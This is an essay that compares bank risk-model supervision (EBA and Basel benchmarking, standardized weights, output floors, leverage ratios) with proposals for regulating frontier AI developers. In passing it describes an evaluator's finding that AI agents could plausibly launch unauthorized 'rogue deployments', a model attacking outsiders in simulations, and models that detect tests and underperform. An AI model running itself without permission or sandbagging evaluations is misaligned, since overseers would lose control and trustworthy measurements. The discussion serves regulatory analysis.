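The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compares banks' internal models of trading risk. It sends every bank the same list of imaginary holdings, and each bank enters them into its systems on the same day. The banks first report what the holdings are worth. A price far from the others may mean that a bank has misread the instructions, so its supervisor can ask for a correction before the risk calculations begin. The banks then keep the holdings unchanged and report how much risk their models calculate for them. The EBA gives supervisors a list of outliers, and the supervisors ask those banks for an explanation.

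The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares the risk figures that all 43 EU banks with an approved model for trading risk produced for the same portfolios. For each portfolio, the EBA takes the figures a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking (Q1 and Q3) and measures disagreement as (Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1). This spread averaged 14 percent for value-at-risk, 27 percent for value-at-risk based on data from a past crisis, and 43 percent for the risk of defaults and downgrades on traded bonds. A spread of 14 percent means that Q3 is about a third larger than Q1, and a spread of 43 percent means that it is two and a half times as large. Half of the banks' figures fall outside the range from Q1 to Q3.

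Some of this spread comes from choices the rules allow. Each bank picks its own crisis period, for example. Among the 22 banks that picked 2008–2009, the spread for a portfolio combining nearly all the holdings was 10 percent, compared with 22 percent for the full group.

The Basel Committee had found similar disagreement a decade earlier, when its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested 17 large international banks. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of required capital was between 24 and 30 percent of the average. If the average was $100 million, two banks with identical holdings could easily have needed $75 million and $125 million. Supervisors visited six of the banks to find out why. When the Committee recalculated value-at-risk using the same length of data and the same method for two other steps, about a third of the variation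 disappeared. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), which covered an earlier round with 15 banks, attributed about a quarter of the variation in that round to multipliers that supervisors had imposed.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 banks' risk estimates for loans to governments, companies and other banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. Unusually high or low risk estimates could have moved a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 percent to 8 or 12 percent. AI developers might likewise agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree on whether either needs stronger safeguards.

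### What happens to the outliers

An unusual estimate can still be correct. Supervisors gave the EBA their assessments of 39 of the banks in its trading exercise. They considered 25 consistent with the benchmarks and accepted explanations from 12 others. These banks often explained that they used a different method or that the test portfolios did not resemble their business. Supervisors gave low priority to the remaining two cases, an unexplained underestimate and an unexplained overestimate.

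The EBA's comparison for ordinary loans uses banks' real portfolios, and supervisors found more problems with the banks' estimates. According to the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), they judged 10 to 13 percent of estimates in several types of lending to be unjustifiably low, but rarely judged more than 5 percent to be unjustifiably high. If the errors were random, one would expect roughly as many in each direction.

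Supervisors don't always need the comparison to find such errors. In 49 percent of their responses, they said they had not used the results to identify new underestimates, in many cases because they were already dealing with the problem. But Risk.net's *EU banks punished over lowball credit risk estimates* reported that 17 outlier banks faced follow-up inspections after an earlier round, and that two of them would need additional capital.

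### The same borrower at different banks

A comparison is more informative when the supervisor also knows what each firm would gain from a low estimate. Banks often lend to a large company jointly, in a syndicate, and each member makes its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans.

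Behn and colleagues saw the same pattern in Germany. Plosser and Santos found that it remained after they accounted for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic, and that it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower.

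*Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the working paper that preceded the published study, found differences of up to one percentage point in the average probability of default across a portfolio. Under the Basel formula, reporting a default probability of 1 percent instead of 2 percent on the €100 million loan in the earlier example would lower its capital requirement from about €9.2 million to €7.4 million.

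There are too few AI developers for a statistical study like this one. A regulator could still record whether a developer had a model close to a capability threshold when it estimated the risk. It could also have developers assess one another's models from the same evidence the owner used. If a company rated its own model as much safer than its competitors did, the regulator would have reason to look more closely, though competitors may exaggerate the risk.

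### A common case for AI developers

An AI exercise could follow the same order as the EBA's:

1. An organizer, preferably a regulator, prepares a case. It could give developers a reference model, such as one with downloadable weights, to test by their own methods. The answers would then reflect differences in both testing and judgment. A fixed file of test results, safeguards and past incidents would isolate judgment, because every developer would have the same evidence. A written scenario could describe a model that does not exist yet, at the cost of relying more on assumptions.
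2. The organizer defines the event precisely. For example: within a year of the model's first use inside the company, its agents run for at least a week on outside computers without anyone's permission. Developers answer a few factual questions about the case so that the organizer can correct misunderstandings, as the EBA does by comparing prices.
3. Without seeing one another's answers, developers state the probability of the event, the lowest and highest probabilities they would consider reasonable, and the chance of each step leading to it. They also give the verbal rating they would use, which would show whether Anthropic's "low" means the same as another company's.
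4. The organizer compares the answers and asks outliers to explain theirs in writing. Developers may revise their answers, but the originals stay on file.
5. Each developer's regulator compares these answers with the developer's assessment of its own models. If a company thinks that weak monitoring makes the reference model dangerous, it should have to explain why similar monitoring is good enough for its own.

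The last step matters because a hypothetical case shows potential differences but doesn't show how far firms misjudge their real risks, as the EBA says of its test portfolios. A developer could assess the reference case carefully and still be lenient with its own products.

Suppose five developers receive the same evidence file and estimate the probability of the event defined above:

| Developer | Estimate | Compared with the median | If the true probability is 1% | If the true probability is 10% |
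|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2 times | 2 times too high | 5 times too low |
| B | 1.5% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times too high | 7 times too low |
| C | 1% | equal | correct | 10 times too low |
| D | 0.8% | 0.8 times | slightly too low | 13 times too low |
| E | 0.1% | one-tenth | 10 times too low | 100 times too low |

The regulator knows only the first three columns. From these it can tell that E is an outlier and ask for an explanation. E may have overlooked a way around the safeguards, or it may have noticed a protection that the others missed. But if the true probability is 10 percent, every developer is far too optimistic. Even C's estimate, which looks the most normal, is too low by a factor of ten, and the regulator cannot detect these errors from its three columns.

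To detect optimism that all the developers share, a regulator needs a benchmark from outside the group. It could put the same case to independent evaluators, although they may have learned from the same research and share the developers' blind spots. It could also ask developers for short-term forecasts alongside the case, then soon check these against outcomes to see whether the whole group was too optimistic.

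The EBA can check banks' estimates of default risk against the number of borrowers who actually default. It found that banks' average estimates were still above ten-year default rates, but that since 2022 defaults had risen for most types of retail lending, in some cases by more than the estimates had. If most banks had been slow to update their estimates, comparing the banks only with each other would not have revealed the delay.

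### METR's pilot and the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

The closest existing exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, along with information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a report on all four after the companies decided which confidential information it could disclose.

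METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

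METR's pilot had one evaluator judge four companies, rather than having many banks judge the same portfolio, as a bank exercise does. Using one evaluator makes the judgments easier to compare, but if METR misunderstands a risk, it may do so at all four companies. The pilot did not collect the companies' own estimates for a common case, so it does not show which of them is unusually optimistic. METR also tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety," so readers learned about the group as a whole, and any differences METR found between companies would mostly have stayed in the private reports.

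In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more errors.

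A competitor's tests can find problems that a developer's own tests miss, and the exchange showed that two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, were willing to test each other's models. But they used different tests and did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so the results give little evidence of whether the two companies would rate the same danger similarly.

### Few firms, different definitions and confidential information

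With only a handful of developers, averages are unreliable and anonymity is hard to preserve. Bank supervisors have the same problem with specialized products. When only three banks reported value-at-risk for certain complex credit portfolios, the EBA withheld the statistics because they would have been unreliable and might have identified the banks. The spread measure also works badly for small groups. It is 30 percent for the five developers above, and it would still be 30 percent if E had answered 0.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

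Regulators can partly make up for this by using more cases. The EBA's exercise has 105 separate instruments. If five developers were equally cautious, each would, on average, give the lowest estimate in about four of 20 unrelated cases. The chance that at least one of them would do so ten or more times is only about 1 percent, so a regulator should ask a developer that did to explain its estimates. More cases would not reveal optimism that all five share.

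Different definitions are easier to deal with. In the EBA's 2024 exercise, the average spread in the prices of foreign-exchange contracts was 19 percent. After the EBA clarified how banks should record certain contracts, the spread fell to 3 percent in 2025. Much of the earlier disagreement was apparently about the instructions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their capability thresholds differently, so asking each whether a model is "dangerous" would produce the same confusion. A common case that specifies the event avoids this confusion, but it can't establish whose threshold is right. Precise instructions will not remove every difference, since the average spread was 8 percent even when banks used the regulator's standardized calculation.

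Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle when developers assess a hypothetical case than when they assess a real model, because they can answer without revealing how their own systems work. To examine real models, METR relied on private reports and let companies remove confidential details. It also let any company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved disclosures. A company expecting an unfavourable result could have withdrawn, so the companies that remain in such an exercise may look better than the industry as a whole. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced this design, and it wants clearer standards for what evaluators and the public can see. Bank supervisors do not depend on goodwill, because EU law requires banks to submit their data.

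Antitrust law limits what competitors can share, and sharing through a third party is not automatically legal. The organizer could reduce the legal risk by collecting each developer's answers separately and excluding prices, customers and release dates. An agreement among developers to delay a release would need more protection, such as the antitrust exemption that Thomas proposes for his industry body. An exercise limited to risk estimates should be easier to defend, particularly if a statute requires it.

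### Pressure toward the least cautious answer

Firms also learn from benchmarking how they compare with their competitors. The EBA (2025) lists this as one of the purposes of the exercise in its technical standards. A bank that learns its estimates are too low may correct them, but a cautious bank may learn that it holds more capital than it needs to match its peers.

The same could happen in the five-developer example. Suppose A and B lower their estimates to the median of 1 percent, while E stays at 0.1 percent. The spread falls from 30 to 11 percent, which looks like progress, but the outlier has not moved. The average estimate has also dropped from 1.08 to 0.78 percent, without any new evidence that the model is safer.

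A narrower spread among banks' risk estimates does not prove that they are accurate. The average spread in value-at-risk fell from 27 percent in 2021 to 14 percent in 2025, which the EBA plausibly attributes to calmer markets, clearer instructions and better data. The Basel Committee considers some diversity in models desirable, because banks that all measured risk in the same way could make the financial system less stable. Similarly, AI developers that all relied on the same test would all miss the risks it failed to detect.

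The EU rules offer a partial remedy by treating underestimates more strictly than overestimates. They require supervisors to investigate large differences between banks, but to order corrections only where a bank underestimates its capital requirement without a good reason. An AI regulator could do the same, and never ask a developer to justify being more cautious than the others. It could also share the arguments behind developers' estimates without the numbers, so that a developer would need a better reason to change its estimate than knowing that its competitors' estimates were lower.

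## Compute thresholds and capability tiers as the default rule

A regulator can compare developers' estimates to decide which developer to question, but the comparison does not show what to require of that developer in the meantime. Bank supervisors have a default for this situation, the standardized approach, which a bank must use if it lacks or has lost permission to use an internal model. This approach does not depend on trust in the bank's judgment.

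### Risk weights from a table

For a loan to a company, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* relies mainly on the borrower's rating from an outside credit agency:

| Rating | AAA to AA– | A+ to A– | BBB+ to BBB– | BB+ to BB– | Below BB– | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 150% | 100% |

A €100 million loan to a company rated A therefore adds €50 million to risk-weighted assets, and at an 8 percent requirement the bank needs €4 million of capital. The bank, its auditor and its supervisor would all get this figure without examining a model or waiting for losses.

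The weakness appears when a class contains very different borrowers. Suppose two unrated manufacturers, both too large for the 85 percent weight that small and medium-sized firms receive, borrow €100 million each. One has a 0.25 percent probability of default and the other 5 percent. The table requires €8 million of capital for each loan. The internal-model formula, with the same loss given default and maturity as in the earlier example, would require about €4 million for the safer loan and €12 million for the riskier one. The total is about €16 million under either method. But if the bank replaces the safer loan with a second risky one, the formula's total rises to about €24 million while the table's stays at €16 million. *Credit risk*, by Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes its proposal to narrow this gap with a more risk-sensitive treatment of unrated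 companies.

The Basel Committee partly corrects for such errors by making banks examine their borrowers at least once a year. If a bank finds that a rated company is riskier than its rating implies, it must use at least the next higher weight, which raises its capital requirement. Under this approach, a bank may never use its own findings to justify a lower weight.

### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

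The closest equivalent in AI law is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold sorts models into classes without anyone having to judge how dangerous they are.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets the higher one, for models presumed to pose systemic risk. The lower one is the Commission's own rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, a term the Act does not define in numbers. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. New York and Illinois use the same two figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier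 AI Systems*.

| Place | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Any | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| EU | Over 10²⁵ | Any | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
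| California | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days |
| California | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Also a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 |

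Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's reporting deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the revenue test for audits.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. In California, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors, no sales and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have only the lighter duties. The state's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. It is also unclear how much the revenue test helps small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei supports such exemptions to protect small companies, but that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions spare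 them the costs.

According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature later replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Compute spending is closer to a measure of capability, but revenue is easier for outsiders to verify because it appears in company accounts. The change exempted companies that spend heavily before they sell anything.

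### Calculating a model's compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For a large model that uses every parameter on every token, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because the model performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

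6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This model exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but uses less than a fifth of the compute needed to reach the American threshold. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both.

An inspector can check the answer against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the training time in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at half that speed, would together perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish training the smaller model in about three weeks. If the developer's records showed three months of training on those chips, the inspector would have reason to ask questions. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, which matters only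 for models near a threshold.

### How compute misstates risk

The most familiar problem is that developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet V3 competed with leading American models of the time. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with relatively little further training. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

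A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as developers use more compute. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those models will no longer be at the frontier. The European Commission can adjust its thresholds, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates every year from January 2027. The department must also consider how easily outsiders could verify a new definition, which favours keeping a simple numerical threshold.

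Computation after training is harder to account for. A model can often solve more difficult problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If 1,000 copies of the 200-billion-parameter model each wrote a million tokens about one problem, they would use 4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/45,000 of the training compute. This could make the system considerably more capable, but the EU's threshold counts only computation that improves the model before deployment.

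Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from compute that it does not have to count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. A stronger model with 1 trillion parameters generated 100 billion of those tokens, which took another 2 × 10²³. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would count both amounts but not the compute used to train the stronger model. The total, 8 × 10²³, is less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Banks similarly used securitization to get around the 1988 risk weights. The December 2025 version of New York's law addressed the problem by covering distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million. California's law has no such provision, and New York has since rewritten its law to follow California's more closely.

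Specialized models may fall outside the rules at any level of compute. In the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to play chess or predict the weather is not a general-purpose model, and the state laws also cover only models designed for general use. Excluding specialized models is sensible for chess but less so for biology. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because of the danger of misuse, but none of the thresholds above would have required them to do so.

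Compute also doesn't measure how a model behaves. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 did. A compute table would probably have put both in the same class, as the Basel table does with the two unrated manufacturers.

### Compute as a first filter

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure at present, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before a model exists, because they reserve computing power well in advance. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run, and notice within two weeks if the model is going to cross the threshold.

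Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes using compute only to select models for closer examination. An outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

This largely answers the complaint that compute exaggerates the danger of some models, because the developer of a harmless model would lose only the time and money spent on testing it. It works poorly for models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests, since a distilled or specialized model might never reach the tests. Such models need another way into the system. In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a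 panel of scientists, but someone has to notice the model first.

### Default capability tiers

A regulator could instead classify models by what they can do. It would choose a set of standard tests, specify how to run them and decide which scores separate one tier from the next. Each tier would have the same duties for every developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability levels in their safety frameworks, but each company defines its own, and California's law lets them. A public version might look like this:

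| Tier | Result on the standard tests | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little help with anything dangerous beyond what a web search provides | Publish the results and report incidents |
| 2 | In at least one area, significant help to people with basic training | Also prove the safeguards work before release, and protect the model from theft |
| 3 | In at least one area, able to replace rare specialists | Also meet these duties before using the model internally, and admit embedded evaluators |

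The most dangerous result in any area should determine the tier. An average would let a model that is excellent at hacking qualify for Tier 1 because it knows little chemistry. If the tests cannot rule out a higher tier, the model should go into that tier. Otherwise developers would benefit when tests stop measuring progress, as Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research already have.

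Capability tiers take far more work to apply than a compute threshold. A developer can calculate compute in a few minutes from records it already keeps, while good capability tests require specialists, who are scarce. Specialists also disagree, as the chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 did. Standard tests would need fixed tasks and scoring to give the same result whoever runs them, even though expert judgment might capture more of the danger.

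A compute figure is available earlier than test results, since a developer can test only a model that exists. Tests are better for detecting the effects of later changes. The regulator can have a developer repeat them after the developer gives a model new tools or more time to reason, and can apply them to a distilled or specialized model as easily as to any other.

Developers can manipulate both compute counts and capability tests. A developer can stop training just short of a compute threshold, or move work into categories that do not count toward it. Lying about the total is riskier, because the figure has to match records of chips and electricity. Tests offer more opportunities for manipulation, since a developer can make a model look weak by giving it poor tools or few attempts, or by training it to refuse the kinds of questions on the tests. Outside testers could make this harder by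 keeping some questions secret and counting the best result from several set-ups, but they would still have trouble with a model that detects a test and underperforms on it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues against starting with detailed rules, which are easy to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and making the requirements more specific over time, partly because developers are best placed to improve safety practices. This is persuasive for safeguards, where nobody yet knows what works best, but less so for deciding which tier a model belongs in. German banks' risk estimates became less accurate when capital requirements depended on them, and there are too few AI evaluators to provide the close oversight the paper assumes. A regulator could therefore fix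 the tests and tiers in detail while leaving developers some choice of safeguards.

That would take work that has barely begun. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

### An earned right to different duties

The EU already lets a developer contest the duties that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must prove, for example with benchmark results, that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission can reverse a favourable decision if the facts change substantially or the developer's information proves misleading.

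This procedure is a small version of the one banks go through to get permission to use their internal models, but its standard is relative to the most advanced AI models. Those keep improving, so a model could become exempt from the duties because competitors had overtaken it, even if it was as dangerous as before. Tiers based on fixed capabilities would avoid this.

A complete system could combine compute, tests and self-assessment in this order:

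1. A model enters the system if its training compute exceeds a threshold or the regulator designates it.
2. The standard tests put the model in a tier, and the duties of that tier apply at once.
3. A developer that knows of a danger the tests missed must move its model to a higher tier, just as a bank must raise the weight of a loan that is riskier than its rating.
4. A developer that wants different duties submits a self-assessment to show that they would work at least as well. The default duties apply until the regulator agrees.

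Suppose the tests put a model in Tier 2 because of its knowledge of biology, which would normally require the developer to filter every conversation. The developer offers the model only to 40 research laboratories, and the filters keep blocking their legitimate work. It could ask to replace the filters with identity checks and a record of every request. The model should still stay in Tier 2, because safeguards can fail, as Anthropic's filters did. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to declassify a model. But the regulator could accept the identity checks and records as another way to meet the tier's duties. Some minimum duties should remain no matter how favourable the self-assessment is.

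Developers will seek permission to use their own risk assessments only if the default is fairly strict. Four of the largest American banks preferred the standardized approach once regulators proposed to limit the savings from internal models. AI developers would likewise have little reason to submit a detailed self-assessment if the default duties were easy to meet. But a strict default also gives developers more to gain from an optimistic self-assessment, so the regulator should keep running the standard tests on models whose developers have permission to depart from the default.

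Smaller developers could stay on the default rule, as most German banks did. They could then operate without a large risk department and without proving that their own judgment is reliable, though some of their duties might be stricter than their models require.

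## Floors that limit what a self-assessment can lower

A developer allowed to depart from the default duties might argue for dropping nearly all of them. Bank regulators faced the same problem with internal models and responded with floors that limit how far a bank's own estimates can lower its capital requirement.

### Three bank floors

An input floor is a minimum value for an estimate that a bank puts into the regulator's formula. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that the 2017 reforms set such floors wherever banks may still use their own credit models. For a loan to a company, the estimated probability of default must be at least 0.05 percent, and a bank that estimates its own losses on an unsecured loan must assume a loss of at least 25 percent after a default. For the earlier €100 million loan with a 1 percent probability of default,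 a bank that expected to lose only 10 percent after a default would need €1.6 million of capital without the floor and €4.1 million with it.

Input floors raise only extremely low estimates. Banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent for the safest German loans that Behn and colleagues studied. That is just above today's minimum, so the floor would have corrected very little of the understatement.

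The output floor applies to the final result, however the bank calculated it. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 million under the standardized approach and $55 million under its own models. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standardized figure, so the bank must use $72.5 million. At an 8 percent requirement, it needs $5.8 million of capital instead of $4.4 million. If its models produced $40 million, it would still need $5.8 million, so it would gain nothing by lowering its estimates below the floor.

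This floor would have done better in Germany if it had applied to the safest loans alone and all the borrowers had been large and unrated. It would then have required €5.80 of capital for each €100 lent, while the banks' estimates implied €1.90 and the actual defaults €6.10. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank with high modelled risk elsewhere could stay above it and still understate the risk of its safest loans.

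The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. A bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, must equal at least 3 percent of everything it has lent, invested or promised. The risk-based minimum for the same capital is 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Leaving aside the extra buffers that banks also need, the leverage ratio therefore requires more capital when risk-weighted assets are less than half of the total. A bank with $100 million of assets and $40 million of risk-weighted assets would need $2.4 million under the risk-based rule and $3 million under the leverage ratio, so it must hold $3 million.

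### Where the floors stand

Under the Committee's original timetable, the output floor would have started at 50 percent in 2022 and reached 72.5 percent in January 2027. The EU started in 2025, and Britain will start at 60 percent in January 2027. Both will reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

The EU has also weakened its floor by letting it depend on the kind of estimate it is supposed to limit. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may use a standardized weight of 65 percent instead of 100 percent for an unrated company if the bank itself estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5 percent or less. That cuts the floor on such a loan from €5.80 to €3.77 for each €100.

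The United States has had a stricter floor. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a 2010 law called the Collins Amendment led regulators to make the largest banks calculate their capital requirements under both the standardized approach and their own models, then meet the higher one, which is in effect an output floor of 100 percent. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) reports that the standardized approach already determines the requirement for most of the biggest banks, so those banks' credit models have had little influence on it.

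In March 2026, American regulators proposed to stop using those models. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies involved, says that the largest banks would make one calculation instead of two. Regulators would set the weights for loans and operational risk, but banks' judgment would still matter because a company that a bank's own rating system classed as investment grade would have a weight of 65 percent instead of 100. The agencies expect about 53 percent of the biggest banks' corporate exposures to qualify for the lower weight.

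Banks could still model market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, but the standardized figure would become a cap on the requirement for that risk. If trading were a bank's only activity and its standardized figure were 100, the two systems would compare like this:

| Model's figure | Basel output floor | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 72.5 | 55 |
| 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

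Under the American proposal, a model could lower a bank's requirement without limit but could never raise it above the standardized figure. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) gave this as one reason he cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against the plan. He warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries copied it.

The agencies estimate that the plan, lower surcharges for the biggest banks and changes to stress tests would together reduce large banks' requirements for the best-quality capital by 4.8 percent, or about $42 billion. The new calculation alone would raise those requirements by 1.4 percent, so the reduction comes from the other changes. The Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on final rules on December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

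American regulators have already relaxed the leverage ratio. Until April 2026, the largest banking groups needed 5 percent and their bank subsidiaries 6 percent. Each group now needs 3 percent plus half of a surcharge based on its importance to the financial system, and the subsidiaries' requirement is capped at 4 percent. Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025), in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, put the reduction in required capital at $13 billion for the groups and $219 billion for the subsidiaries, although nearly all of the subsidiaries' capital must stay within the group. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, objected that the change weakened the ratio as a backstop.

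### The few banks still modelling market risk

In 2025, 43 EU banks had an approved model for trading risk. New international trading-book rules replace those models with more demanding ones, and Risk.net's *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* reports that only four banks are known to be applying to use the new models. An earlier Risk.net article, *Party's over as more banks drop internal models for market risk*, reported that at least three of Europe's systemically important banks planned to stop using their market-risk models to calculate capital requirements.

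The output floor is part of the reason. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, also from Risk.net, explains that a bank's credit models can use up the whole saving that the floor allows. Suppose a bank has standardized figures of 80 for loans and 20 for trading, and its credit models cut the 80 to 50. Its total is now 70, already below the floor of 72.5. A trading model that cut the 20 to 10 would be expensive to build and save no capital.

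The trading rules also discourage banks from using internal models. A trading desk must use the standardized approach if its model does not track the desk's actual profits and losses closely enough, and some desks have failed this test for reasons that may be unrelated to the quality of their models. Banks also need enough observed prices for each risk they model, and data vendors have been slow to supply them because so few banks use the models. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) eases both conditions until the end of 2029. It also lets a bank cancel any increase in its capital requirement that the new rules would cause. The Commission argues that European banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage, particularly against American ones, which gives some support to Barr's warning.

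Britain has the same problem. It published final rules in January 2026, but Pithia and Lagan report in *FRTB regulation* that its regulator has since proposed changes to encourage more banks to use the models.

Floors probably removed the reason to model market risk at banks whose credit models already lower their capital requirements to the minimum. They can't explain the whole retreat, since the EU's floor will be only 60 percent when the trading rules start there in January 2027. But banks planning a costly new model will also consider the floor in 2030. The United States may provide a better test. If American banks also avoid the models when there is no output floor, the other requirements are more likely the cause.

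### Simple rules and their critics

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simple rules in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee using a rule of thumb, without knowing any physics. Haldane argued that regulators should also prefer simple rules, because banks have too little data to estimate thousands of parameters well, and because every extra parameter gives them another way to lower their requirements. Among roughly 100 large banks, the leverage ratio before the 2008 crisis was a better predictor of failure than the risk-weighted ratio.

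His critics reply that simple rules favour risky borrowers, as the 1988 risk weights did, and an output floor can do the same. Suppose a bank's only loans are €100 million each to two unrated manufacturers, each with a default probability of 0.25 percent. The internal-model formula requires about €8 million of capital for the two loans, but the output floor raises this to €11.6 million. If the bank replaced one manufacturer with a borrower four times as likely to default, the formula's total would still be under €11.6 million, so the bank could charge the new borrower more interest without needing extra capital.

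A leverage ratio has the same effect when it determines a bank's capital requirement. The bank above that needed $3 million could exchange $10 million of government bonds for company loans and still need $3 million. Aiken and colleagues gave this as the main reason for the American cut, and concluded that a leverage ratio works best as a backstop to risk-based rules.

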